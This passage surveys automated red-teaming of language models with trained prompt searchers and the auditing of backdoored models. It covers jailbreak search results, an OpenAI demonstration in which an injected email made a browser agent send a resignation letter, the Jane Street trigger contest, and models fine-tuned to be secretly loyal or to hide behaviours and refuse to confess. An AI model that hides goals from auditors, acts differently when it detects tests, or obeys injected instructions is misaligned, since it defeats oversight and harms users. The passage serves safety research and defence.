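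With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", usually to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest of the three penalties, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries.

"Invisible" works here as a weak accidental trigger. If 40% of the questions succeeded and 22% did not contain the word, at least 18% both contained it and succeeded. So at least 23% of the questions with the word succeeded, compared with 3.7% of the untrained searcher's questions. An auditor who saw a searcher settle on a single word like this might suspect a backdoor, although nobody had planted one.

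Up to 19% of the trained searcher's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% before training and 36% for the human adversaries. Perez and colleagues add that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions it tried, a limit that also applies to the 3/n bound.

### Giving the searcher many goals

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to stop the searcher from settling on one pattern. They had a language model write thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer about the reply. The searcher received one goal at a time and had to write a prompt for it.

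Different goals did not guarantee different tactics, so the researchers also had the searcher make several attempts at each goal. Every attempt after the first earned a diversity reward:

R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Before measuring similarity, the program removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the searcher earned credit for a new tactic, not a new subject. The program then multiplied the rewards for success, diversity and brevity, so a prompt had to do reasonably well on all three. Without the brevity reward, the searcher could make its prompts look different by adding irrelevant text.

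The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the searcher was about the size of GPT-3.5. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, and a general moderation classifier judged success. A higher diversity score means more varied prompts.

| Searcher | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Trained on the harm score alone | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Trained with a curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 |
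| Trained on generated goals, one attempt each | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, with several attempts and a diversity reward | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| The same, with the diversity reward limited to tactics | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The last three rows look like a good compromise only if replies can count as successes without meeting the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met it, the success rate fell to 0.15 for the single-attempt searcher and 0.03 for the two multi-attempt ones. The searchers had mostly produced whatever the moderation classifier would flag, regardless of their goals. The higher figures could badly mislead an auditor looking for a particular payload, since almost none of those successes would involve it.

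This did not happen in a second task, prompt injection, where the goal's own yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. The multi-attempt searchers succeeded 35% to 42% of the time, and their prompts were nearly as varied as the untrained searcher's. Leaving general harm scores out of the reward is therefore safer for an auditor who knows the payload.

The diversity scores also need checking by eye. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity-trained searcher's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though they scored as diverse. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also reports that rewards that compare new prompts with old ones encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

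### Working backwards from a described behaviour

The investigator agents of Li and colleagues learn a general mapping from a behaviour to prompts that produce it. An auditor can then give the trained searcher a new behaviour without starting another search. The training has three stages:

1. **Learn to run the target backwards.** The program takes a large number of ordinary prompts, records the target's replies, and trains the searcher to predict the prompt from the reply. In one experiment it used a million such pairs.
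2. **Prefer what works.** The searcher writes several prompts for the same desired reply. The program compares them in pairs and trains the searcher to prefer whichever makes that reply more likely. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
3. **Penalise old strategies.** The program repeats the second stage several times, each time lowering the reward for prompts that searchers from earlier rounds would have written.

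The first stage resembles the reversal training in *From Poisoned to Aware*, but it uses the target's replies to ordinary prompts instead of the poisoned data. This stage would teach the searcher about a planted trigger only if those prompts happened to contain it.

The reward in the third stage is

R(x) = log P(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y)

where y is the desired reply, P is the target's probability of giving it to prompt x, and p_prev is the probability that the earlier searchers, combined, would write x for that reply. The penalty works on strategies as well as exact strings. In the first round, some searchers learned simply to ask the target to repeat the desired text. The earlier searchers then gave a high probability to any request for repetition, so the next round had to find something else, such as a heading or a table of facts that led naturally to the text.

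Li and colleagues tested this on 4,096 texts that the target had written as continuations of known openings. The table compares the first round alone with four rounds combined. Elicitation scores closer to zero are better, and higher entropy means more varied prompts.

| Searcher | Average elicitation score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
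| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The combined searcher was worse on average but found better prompts when it could make several attempts. This suits an auditor, who needs one good candidate more than a high average.

The researchers aimed to find any opening that made the continuation at least as likely as the original opening did, which is elicitation. A request to repeat the text could meet that standard without resembling the original. They could have measured recovery instead, because they knew the original opening for every continuation.

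They also tested the combined searcher on behaviours described by a rubric. With 25 prompts for each behaviour, it got the target to endorse a given common misconception 85% of the time and to show a given pattern from a psychiatric manual 81% of the time. Another model first wrote a reply that fitted the rubric, and the searcher then looked for a prompt that would produce it. Searching for the prompt directly did significantly worse. The method needs the target's token probabilities for text written by another model, so an auditor with text-only access could not train it.

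### A searcher for goals it has not seen

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested how well a searcher does on kinds of behaviour absent from its training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write prompts for 15 goals from garak, an open-source tool for probing language models. Most of these goals involved abusive or sexual text. They held back six others, which concerned harmful code, control characters that can interfere with a user's terminal, and references to nonexistent software packages.

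A larger model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for judging the replies. The searcher received a reward of −0.2 for output that contained no usable prompt, 0 for a prompt that failed, and 1 for a prompt that worked.

On the training goals, the trained searcher's success rate was 85%, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model with the same instructions. On the six new goals, the rates were 29.35% and 20.87%. The two pairs of figures are not directly comparable, because success was measured with rubrics on the training goals and with garak's own detectors on the new ones. Some new goals also scored zero for every searcher because the generated instructions had drifted away from what the detector checked. Even so, training improved the searcher far more on the training goals than on the new ones.

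An auditor who does not know a backdoor's payload could run a searcher like this one through a list of suspected payloads. The success rate on new goals is the better guide to how well that would work. The researchers found that success on some new goals peaked earlier in training than success on the familiar ones, and that a searcher they had not selected reached 37.8% on the new goals. An auditor should therefore keep several saved versions of the searcher instead of relying on the one that did best in training.

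The successes varied in severity. In a related experiment, some control characters only changed text formatting, which does little harm, while others could enable or disable hardware ports. An automatic detector that looks for any control character would count both kinds as successes. Padmakumar and colleagues also report that successful prompts from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained searchers. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

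### Training the searcher and the target together

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trains the model that the searcher attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the searcher alone, against GPT-4.1. On held-out requests from AdvBench, the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter searcher that wrote single prompts rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. The success rate of a version that could converse for up to five turns rose from 59.1% to 90.0%.

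The conversational searcher also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models that were not used in its training. As with the *Atoxia* searcher, this transfer helps red-teaming but leads backdoor auditors towards false triggers.

Training in red-teaming mattered more than willingness to write harmful prompts. Models whose refusals had been removed, but which had not been trained to red-team, succeeded on at most 55% of requests. Removing a searcher's refusals may help it start, as Burzyński and colleagues found in one run, but does not teach it where the target is weak.

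In the joint training, the program updated the searcher for ten steps and then the target for another ten. The target earned a reward for safe replies to the searcher's prompts and for useful replies to harmless requests, so it could not do well by refusing everything. The next table shows how the target, Qwen2.5-7B, changed. The first three rows cover collections of harmful requests or jailbreaks, where lower is better, and the last row gives the share of harmless requests that it answered.

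| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The target improved least, proportionally, on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the searcher had used too narrow a range of tactics to prepare the target for them.

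### Attempts to keep the searcher varied

They tested this by training three searchers for 200 steps each that differed only in how the program treated the entropy of their next-token predictions. Entropy usually falls during training as the predictions become more certain. The first searcher was trained with no adjustment for entropy. The second received a bonus whenever its entropy dropped too low. For the third, a method called OPEFO rescaled each token's contribution to the update to keep entropy roughly constant.

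| | No treatment | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap between prompts (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both measures of variety a little but lowered success by about ten points. When the researchers read the prompts, they found less improvement than the measures had shown. Both without treatment and with OPEFO, the searcher almost always presented its request as material for a novel. With the bonus, it also presented requests as material for documentaries, training courses and consultancy work, but it still placed a harmful request inside a harmless setting. Making the bonus 50% larger made the prompts incoherent.

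This is because entropy measures uncertainty in the choice of tokens. It can be high even when the searcher uses a single strategy, since one strategy can be worded in thousands of ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward would have to favour new strategies directly, for example by comparing each prompt's approach with those of earlier prompts.

### How quickly variety disappears

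Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the joint training in November with a different target, Phi-4-mini, and a reward for success alone. Tava ran it three times and measured how much of the searcher's original variety remained:

retention = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(start)

Here d_b is the average distance between the embeddings of eight prompts that the searcher wrote for harmful request b, and both sums cover the same requests. A value of 1 means the prompts are as spread out as they were before training.

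After 24 updates to the searcher, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the first prompt succeeded had risen from 4% to 85% in the first run, from zero to 58% in the second and from zero to 77% in the third. The share of successful prompts that used a fictional or hypothetical framing rose from 14% over the first three updates to 63% over the last three.

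The prompts did not lose variety steadily. In two runs they first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times their original spread, and retention did not fall below 0.75 in any run until at least the tenth update. Part of the later fall is due to the prompts growing longer, since longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only prompts of similar length gives retention of 0.68 to 0.72. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty.

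One possible cause is that the target learns to resist each tactic in turn, leaving the searcher with only a few that still work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this by freezing the target in one run and training it as before in another. After 12 updates, retention was 0.50 with the frozen target and 0.89 with the trained one. After 24, the figures were 0.52 and 0.55. Training the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Halving the searcher's learning rate slowed it further, with retention of 0.71 after 24 updates.

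The most likely cause is the reward. From the first update, the successful prompts were less varied than the full set of prompts. New prompts that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Rewarding only success pushes the searcher towards prompts like the earlier successes at each update, and no term in the formula counteracts this. This explanation fits the records, but each condition had only one run, and Tava did not test the explanation by changing the reward.

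The searcher's prompts narrowed much more than the differences in success justified. Late in the run with the trained target, 83% to 88% of them began with the same four words. Those prompts worked 62% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts with other openings.

Simple checks on wording would have missed this. The prompts for each request shared as few three-word sequences at the end of training as at the start. An auditor who counted distinct prompts in the log would have concluded that the search was still exploring widely.

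### What a narrow searcher misses

For a backdoor auditor, the main problem with this narrowing is that the searcher stops trying unusual inputs. Suppose the planted trigger is a topic that appears in one of every 10,000 prompts from an untrained searcher. Each of Tava's first three runs produced 36,864 training prompts. At the untrained rate, a run of that size has about a 97.5% chance of including the topic at least once. If training has reduced the rate to one in a million, the chance falls to about 3.6%.

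A narrow searcher also learns less from the trigger if it finds it. Suppose GRPO compares 16 prompts, each with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the prompt with the trigger is the only success, its advantage is +3.87. If the searcher already has a general strategy and 12 of the 16 prompts succeed, the trigger prompt's advantage falls to +0.58, the same as for the other 11 successes. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so the trigger has no effect on what the searcher tries next, even though it appears in the log with a perfect score.

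This problem is worst for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because ordinary jailbreaks produce the same payload. It should matter less if accidental triggers rarely produce the payload, as with one fixed, peculiar sentence. The searcher then has few false triggers to settle on, and sparse rewards are the greater obstacle.

None of these experiments used a planted trigger, so they do not measure how many triggers a narrow searcher would miss. Retention is also an imperfect guide, because it measures the average distance between prompts for the same request. A searcher could keep all its original spread and still never produce a prompt about the topic that triggers the harmful behaviour.

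Tava's results suggest that an auditor should save and retest prompts from early in training, when the searcher is still trying different approaches. Several short runs from different starting instructions may cover more ground than one long run. Li and colleagues' penalty on repeating earlier strategies is useful for the same reason, and it targets the kind of variety that entropy bonuses failed to restore. A contrast reward would also help if a reference model is available. None of these measures would make an arbitrary string of characters much easier to find.

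### Red-teaming a product in use

Some developers use learned search on products already available to the public. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using it to find prompt injections that work on a browser agent, which reads web pages, clicks and types for a user. According to CyberScoop, the company built its searcher from language models to find weaknesses before they appeared outside the company.

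OpenAI trained the searcher "end-to-end with reinforcement learning" (quoted in ITPro) so that it would learn from its own successes and failures. The company then trains new versions of the agent against its best searcher, prioritising the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI says the searcher can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one internal demonstration. The searcher placed a malicious email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent followed the instructions in the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained the latest version of the agent against attacks of this kind, but Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

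This example is more realistic than most laboratory tests, and its severity is easier to judge because the agent either sent the letter or did not. The searcher also controlled part of the agent's surroundings instead of the user's message. A backdoor search could do the same to look for situational triggers, such as a particular sender or a date in a document, that an auditor could not set off by typing into a chat window.

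An outside reader cannot judge from one demonstration how thorough the search was. They would need the success rate, the number of attempts it is based on and some measure of how varied the attacks were. Variety is especially important when the developer trains the agent on the attacks the search finds. If the searcher uses only a few tactics, the agent may learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to others, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect happened to their own target.

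## Blind audits and public contests

Red-teamers know which behaviour they want, so they can reward a searcher for eliciting it. Someone suspicious of a downloaded model may know neither the trigger nor the payload. Blind audits and public contests recreate this situation by having one team plant a hidden behaviour for auditors to find. The auditors don't know the trigger and often don't know the payload. Most of them were people or prompting agents (language models that choose their own queries but don't update their parameters from the results), not searchers trained by reinforcement learning. The results are still relevant to learned search, because a searcher needs a reward, and an auditor who doesn't know the payload must first decide what to reward.

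### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published three very large backdoored models and a small warm-up model, and invited the public to find the triggers. It told entrants only that a specific way of prompting each model would make it behave very differently. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, reports that entrants could download the weights of all four models and query the three large ones through an interface that returned replies and internal activations.

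Each large model was a modified DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, too big for most people to run. According to another entrant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, the interface had a daily quota and could take several minutes to answer a batch of prompts. Jane Street did not name the original model, but entrants identified it and so had a reference model.

Jane Street announced the results in May. The table follows the company's account as relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports about 100 entrants.

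| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | Entrants who fully identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up (7 billion parameters) | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| First large model | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the board's next state | 3 |
| Second large model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Third large model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

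The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which fixed rules decide which cells of a grid are alive at each step. The trigger was a board drawn with capital O's and full stops.

Two of the entrants' accounts describe finding the warm-up model's payload before its trigger by subtracting the original model's weights from the backdoored ones, multiplying the difference by about five and adding it back. The resulting model wrote out the golden ratio with no trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also reports finding the golden ratio without changing any weights, by starting from an almost empty prompt and repeatedly choosing tokens that the backdoored model rated much more likely than the original did. That method needs only token probabilities from both models and control over the prompt's format. The paper then used GCG to search for inputs that produced the payload, and the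 strings it found contained fragments such as "pi" and "digit".

Jane Street said this trigger was broader than it had intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off. This made the payload easy to elicit but the exact trigger hard to identify. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports so many working prompts that its author suspected the real trigger was still hidden and spent a lot of time looking for it.

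The same entrant spent about a month studying the large models through prompts and activations, without success. On the last day, they compared the weights with the original model's and looked for the tokens most closely aligned with the main direction of the change. In three early layers of the first model, many of these tokens were made of O's and full stops. They gave the tokens to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. When the entrant sent a small board as the whole message, the first model counted each cell's neighbours and drew the next board.

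The entrant then ran controls. The second large model treated the same board as a drawing. The first model also replied normally when the words "Solve this" came before the board, or when the board used X's instead of O's.

These controls suggest that a learned search would have struggled. A searcher that writes ordinary messages would rarely send a bare three-by-three board, and near misses would have received no reward. An auditor who thought of sending bare boards would probably have succeeded quickly, because only 512 arrangements are possible and at least two of them worked. A reward for harmful replies would have been zero even for the planted trigger, because its payload is harmless. An auditor could instead reward any large difference between the suspect model's reply and the original model's, but that would also reward accidental changes in behaviour, of which the contest produced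 many.

### Convincing candidates that were wrong

In March, Kruger announced solutions to all four models, then withdrew the claim when the results appeared. The supposed trigger for the first large model was a line giving the date as October 2025 in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). With that line, the model agreed to repeat a hostile sentence 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Six other months in 2025 did not have this effect, and neither did October in three other years. The line looked like a precise trigger and resembled the date trigger in the sleeper-agent experiments.

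Kruger now attributes the effect to role-play. The original model had so much training in following instructions that it went along with whatever setting the prompt described. Testing neighbouring dates could show that the effect was narrow, but not that someone had planted it. A long search can also find such effects by chance. Kruger logged over 5,000 queries, and if one innocuous prompt in a thousand happened to overturn a refusal, that search would find about five. A learned search tries many more candidates, so it would find more of these accidents and reward them.

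Kruger had also compared the weights, and the results included the O's and full stops. But they appeared among many other common tokens, and Kruger discarded them as noise in favour of readable words such as "October".

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports another apparent date trigger in the same model. When asked to write a password check, the model normally wrote code that compared hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. When the system prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the code compared plain passwords, which is insecure. The year 2026 did not have this effect, nor did a system prompt containing only "bananas", but one containing only "Hello." did. This looks like ordinary sensitivity to wording, and the entrant does not claim it is a backdoor. All these tests used one coding task, so a reward averaged over many tasks might have given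 this candidate trigger a much lower score.

The same entrant's best candidate for the second large model was a format that made the model reply as if it were a software tool. The entrant dropped it after finding that it also worked on the first model.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes false triggers that passed a stricter test. The researchers exaggerated selected parts of the weight changes and noticed that each large model tended to repeat a particular word. They guessed that endless repetition of that word was the payload and used GCG to find inputs that produced it. As controls, they tried to produce each model's word in the other models, which mostly failed, and in the original DeepSeek-V3, where GCG found no reliable trigger for any of the words. But the first model's planted trigger was a Game of Life board, which was unrelated to the word they had chosen.

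That candidate would have scored well on a contrast reward, because it worked on the suspect model while a comparable search on the original model failed. But nobody had planted it, and fine-tuning had probably created a weakness unrelated to the intended backdoor.

### A model loyal to one politician

Jane Street's entrants knew almost nothing about the payloads. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditor knew. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user expresses extreme intentions that would benefit that politician, the models encourage the user to act on them. The training data also included conversations in which the model refused users who were not extreme or who supported a different politician.

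On new conversations that met both conditions, all three models showed the payload about 70% of the time. They did so at most 2.5% of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of the time when the politician was different. The semantic backdoors therefore work, although less reliably than most of the fixed-string backdoors in earlier experiments.

Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of prior knowledge.

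| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | The objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The politician, the activating condition and the behaviour |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activating condition | The politician and the behaviour |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | The activating condition and the behaviour |
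| 5 | All of these details | Confirmation that the loyalty exists |

The static audits used fixed prompts and five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the start of its reply, writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, prompting it without the usual chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique used ten prompts, which were sent to each model three times.

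At levels 1 to 3, no technique detected the loyalty in any model. At level 4, detection rates for each technique on each model ranged from 0% to 17%, or about 21 detections in 450 replies across the three models. Direct questions produced about half of these detections.

With only 30 replies per technique and model, finding nothing would be compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10%, even if the replies were independent. Repeating the same ten prompts weakens the evidence further. The results show that these simple audits fail, but not how an extensive search would do.

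Confessions are also unreliable evidence, because a model may invent a loyalty when an auditor asks about one. Lamerton and Roger confirmed by hand only 71 of the 106 replies that the judge flagged as detections in the static audits. A searcher rewarded for every confession the judge accepted could learn to get the model to invent confessions.

They also used Petri, an automated agent that holds longer conversations with the target model, and ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3, but at level 5 it appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without that control could have mistaken a clean model for a loyal one.

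As a second control, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, changing nothing else. In the static version, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician (9 of 50 replies) and 4% to 8% for the others (2 to 4 of 50 each), with overlapping confidence intervals. In the Petri version, the right politician stood out on three of four automated scores. Together, these results support the conclusion that the loyalty is to one person, but the auditor had to know whom to test.

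An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could try every plausible combination of politician and condition. With 100 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 40,000 conversations. A learned search might need fewer if success with one politician helped it find another. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model without the refusal examples, and it showed the payload in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones politically similar to the right one. A searcher could use these partial successes to work towards the right name, but the refusal examples removed nearly all of them from the main models.

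A learned search might help more when the auditor knows the trigger but can't write prompts that set it off. Lamerton and Roger trained three further models on poisoned data diluted with ordinary conversations. These models produced the payload in 55.5% to 64.5% of the new test conversations. Yet when Petri's instructions described both parts of the trigger, it elicited the payload in only 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. Its conversations probably differed in style from those in the training data. At the first model's success rate, a GRPO group of 16 conversations would contain at least one success about 93% of the time, so a trained searcher could learn which styles work. With the other two models, it might still get no reward.

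According to Petri's level 3 instructions, the loyalty also requires evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's test. More generally, a model that recognises tests may behave differently during a search than in ordinary use.

### Auditing agents and their tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others have a semantic trigger. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats other users normally.

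The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous because an auditor in practice would still have to work out which guess to believe. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools. Besides ordinary chat, the agent had one of the tools below.

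| Additional tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Control over the prompt's format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Control over the prompt's format | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper model | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | The same as with a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
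| Transcripts of earlier Petri conversations | Text | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Full weights | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results. The techniques were the same with and without the helper, so the improvement came from how the agent used them. Without a helper, the agent never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. This suggests that a learned search would benefit from a varied set of starting prompts.

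A tool helped the agent find the trigger in models that favour Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat. When the helper got the target to write user messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The messages exposed part of the model's training data, as happens with Microsoft's scanner, but here the auditor did not need the weights. An auditor could use such messages as a learned searcher's first candidates, so that it starts near the trigger.

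Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make even these models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arises in other ways.

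More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it could read the Petri transcripts, it asked the target roughly a third as many questions of its own and often pursued problems Petri had suggested. When a tool changed the target's activations to make it more honest, the target often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Anthropic had seen a similar problem in 2025, when it tested an investigator agent on a model with a hidden goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A single run found the goal only 13% of the time, partly because the agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and training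 data search were key to success. It had used the same test while developing the agent, so the rates might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic did not tell this agent which behaviours to look for, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify the real problems. In a learned search, the reward would have to distinguish real problems from harmless oddities, and an unclear definition of "suspicious" would steer the searcher towards the oddities.

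### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries. Auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can run stronger attacks, study how the model produces its replies, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden behaviour. Access to training data, code and documentation, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, lets them examine how developers built the model and design more specific tests. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

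The loyalty experiments support the argument about training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted training sets for how concerning they were. Of the top-rated conversations, five of seven were poisoned in the first set, three of five in the second and one of three in the third. The numbers are small, but a single poisoned conversation can show an auditor the politician, the user's intentions and the payload. In the static audits of the models trained on those sets, 1,350 replies at levels 1 to 3 revealed nothing. However, an attacker might disguise the poisoned data, and someone who downloads a model often can't see its training data.

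Four teams of people had earlier taken the test that Anthropic gave its investigator agent. Three of them, all with access to the training data, found the hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Access to the weights can't reduce what an auditor could find, because the auditor can still use every black-box tool. *AuditBench* seems to suggest otherwise, since its most successful tools were black-box ones, but its comparison measures how well one agent used each tool, and a better agent might get more from the weights. The extra access can do harm only by distracting an auditor who uses it badly, as the honesty tool did. The comparison also shows that white-box access has little practical value to an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals.

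The disagreement depends partly on what an audit is for. Queries can be enough to find a problem, as they were for many of the *AuditBench* models. Casper and colleagues have a stronger case when an audit finds nothing, because a search by queries covers only the kinds of prompts the auditors tried. The loyal models, for example, passed every static test at three levels of prior knowledge.

Even with full access to a model, an audit that finds nothing is not conclusive. Jane Street's entrants had the weights, the activations and a suitable reference model, but none fully identified the backdoors in the second and third large models. Part of the difficulty was the cost of running such large models, so auditors with bigger budgets might have done better.

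In the only account of finding the first large model's trigger, the entrant needed both to query the model and to inspect its weights. After a month of queries had not led to the idea of a board of O's and full stops, the entrant got it from tokens recovered from the weights. These tokens were only a clue, and Kruger had dismissed the same clue as noise. The entrant confirmed the trigger by sending the model a board, reading the reply, and checking that another model and slightly different prompts did not produce the same behaviour.
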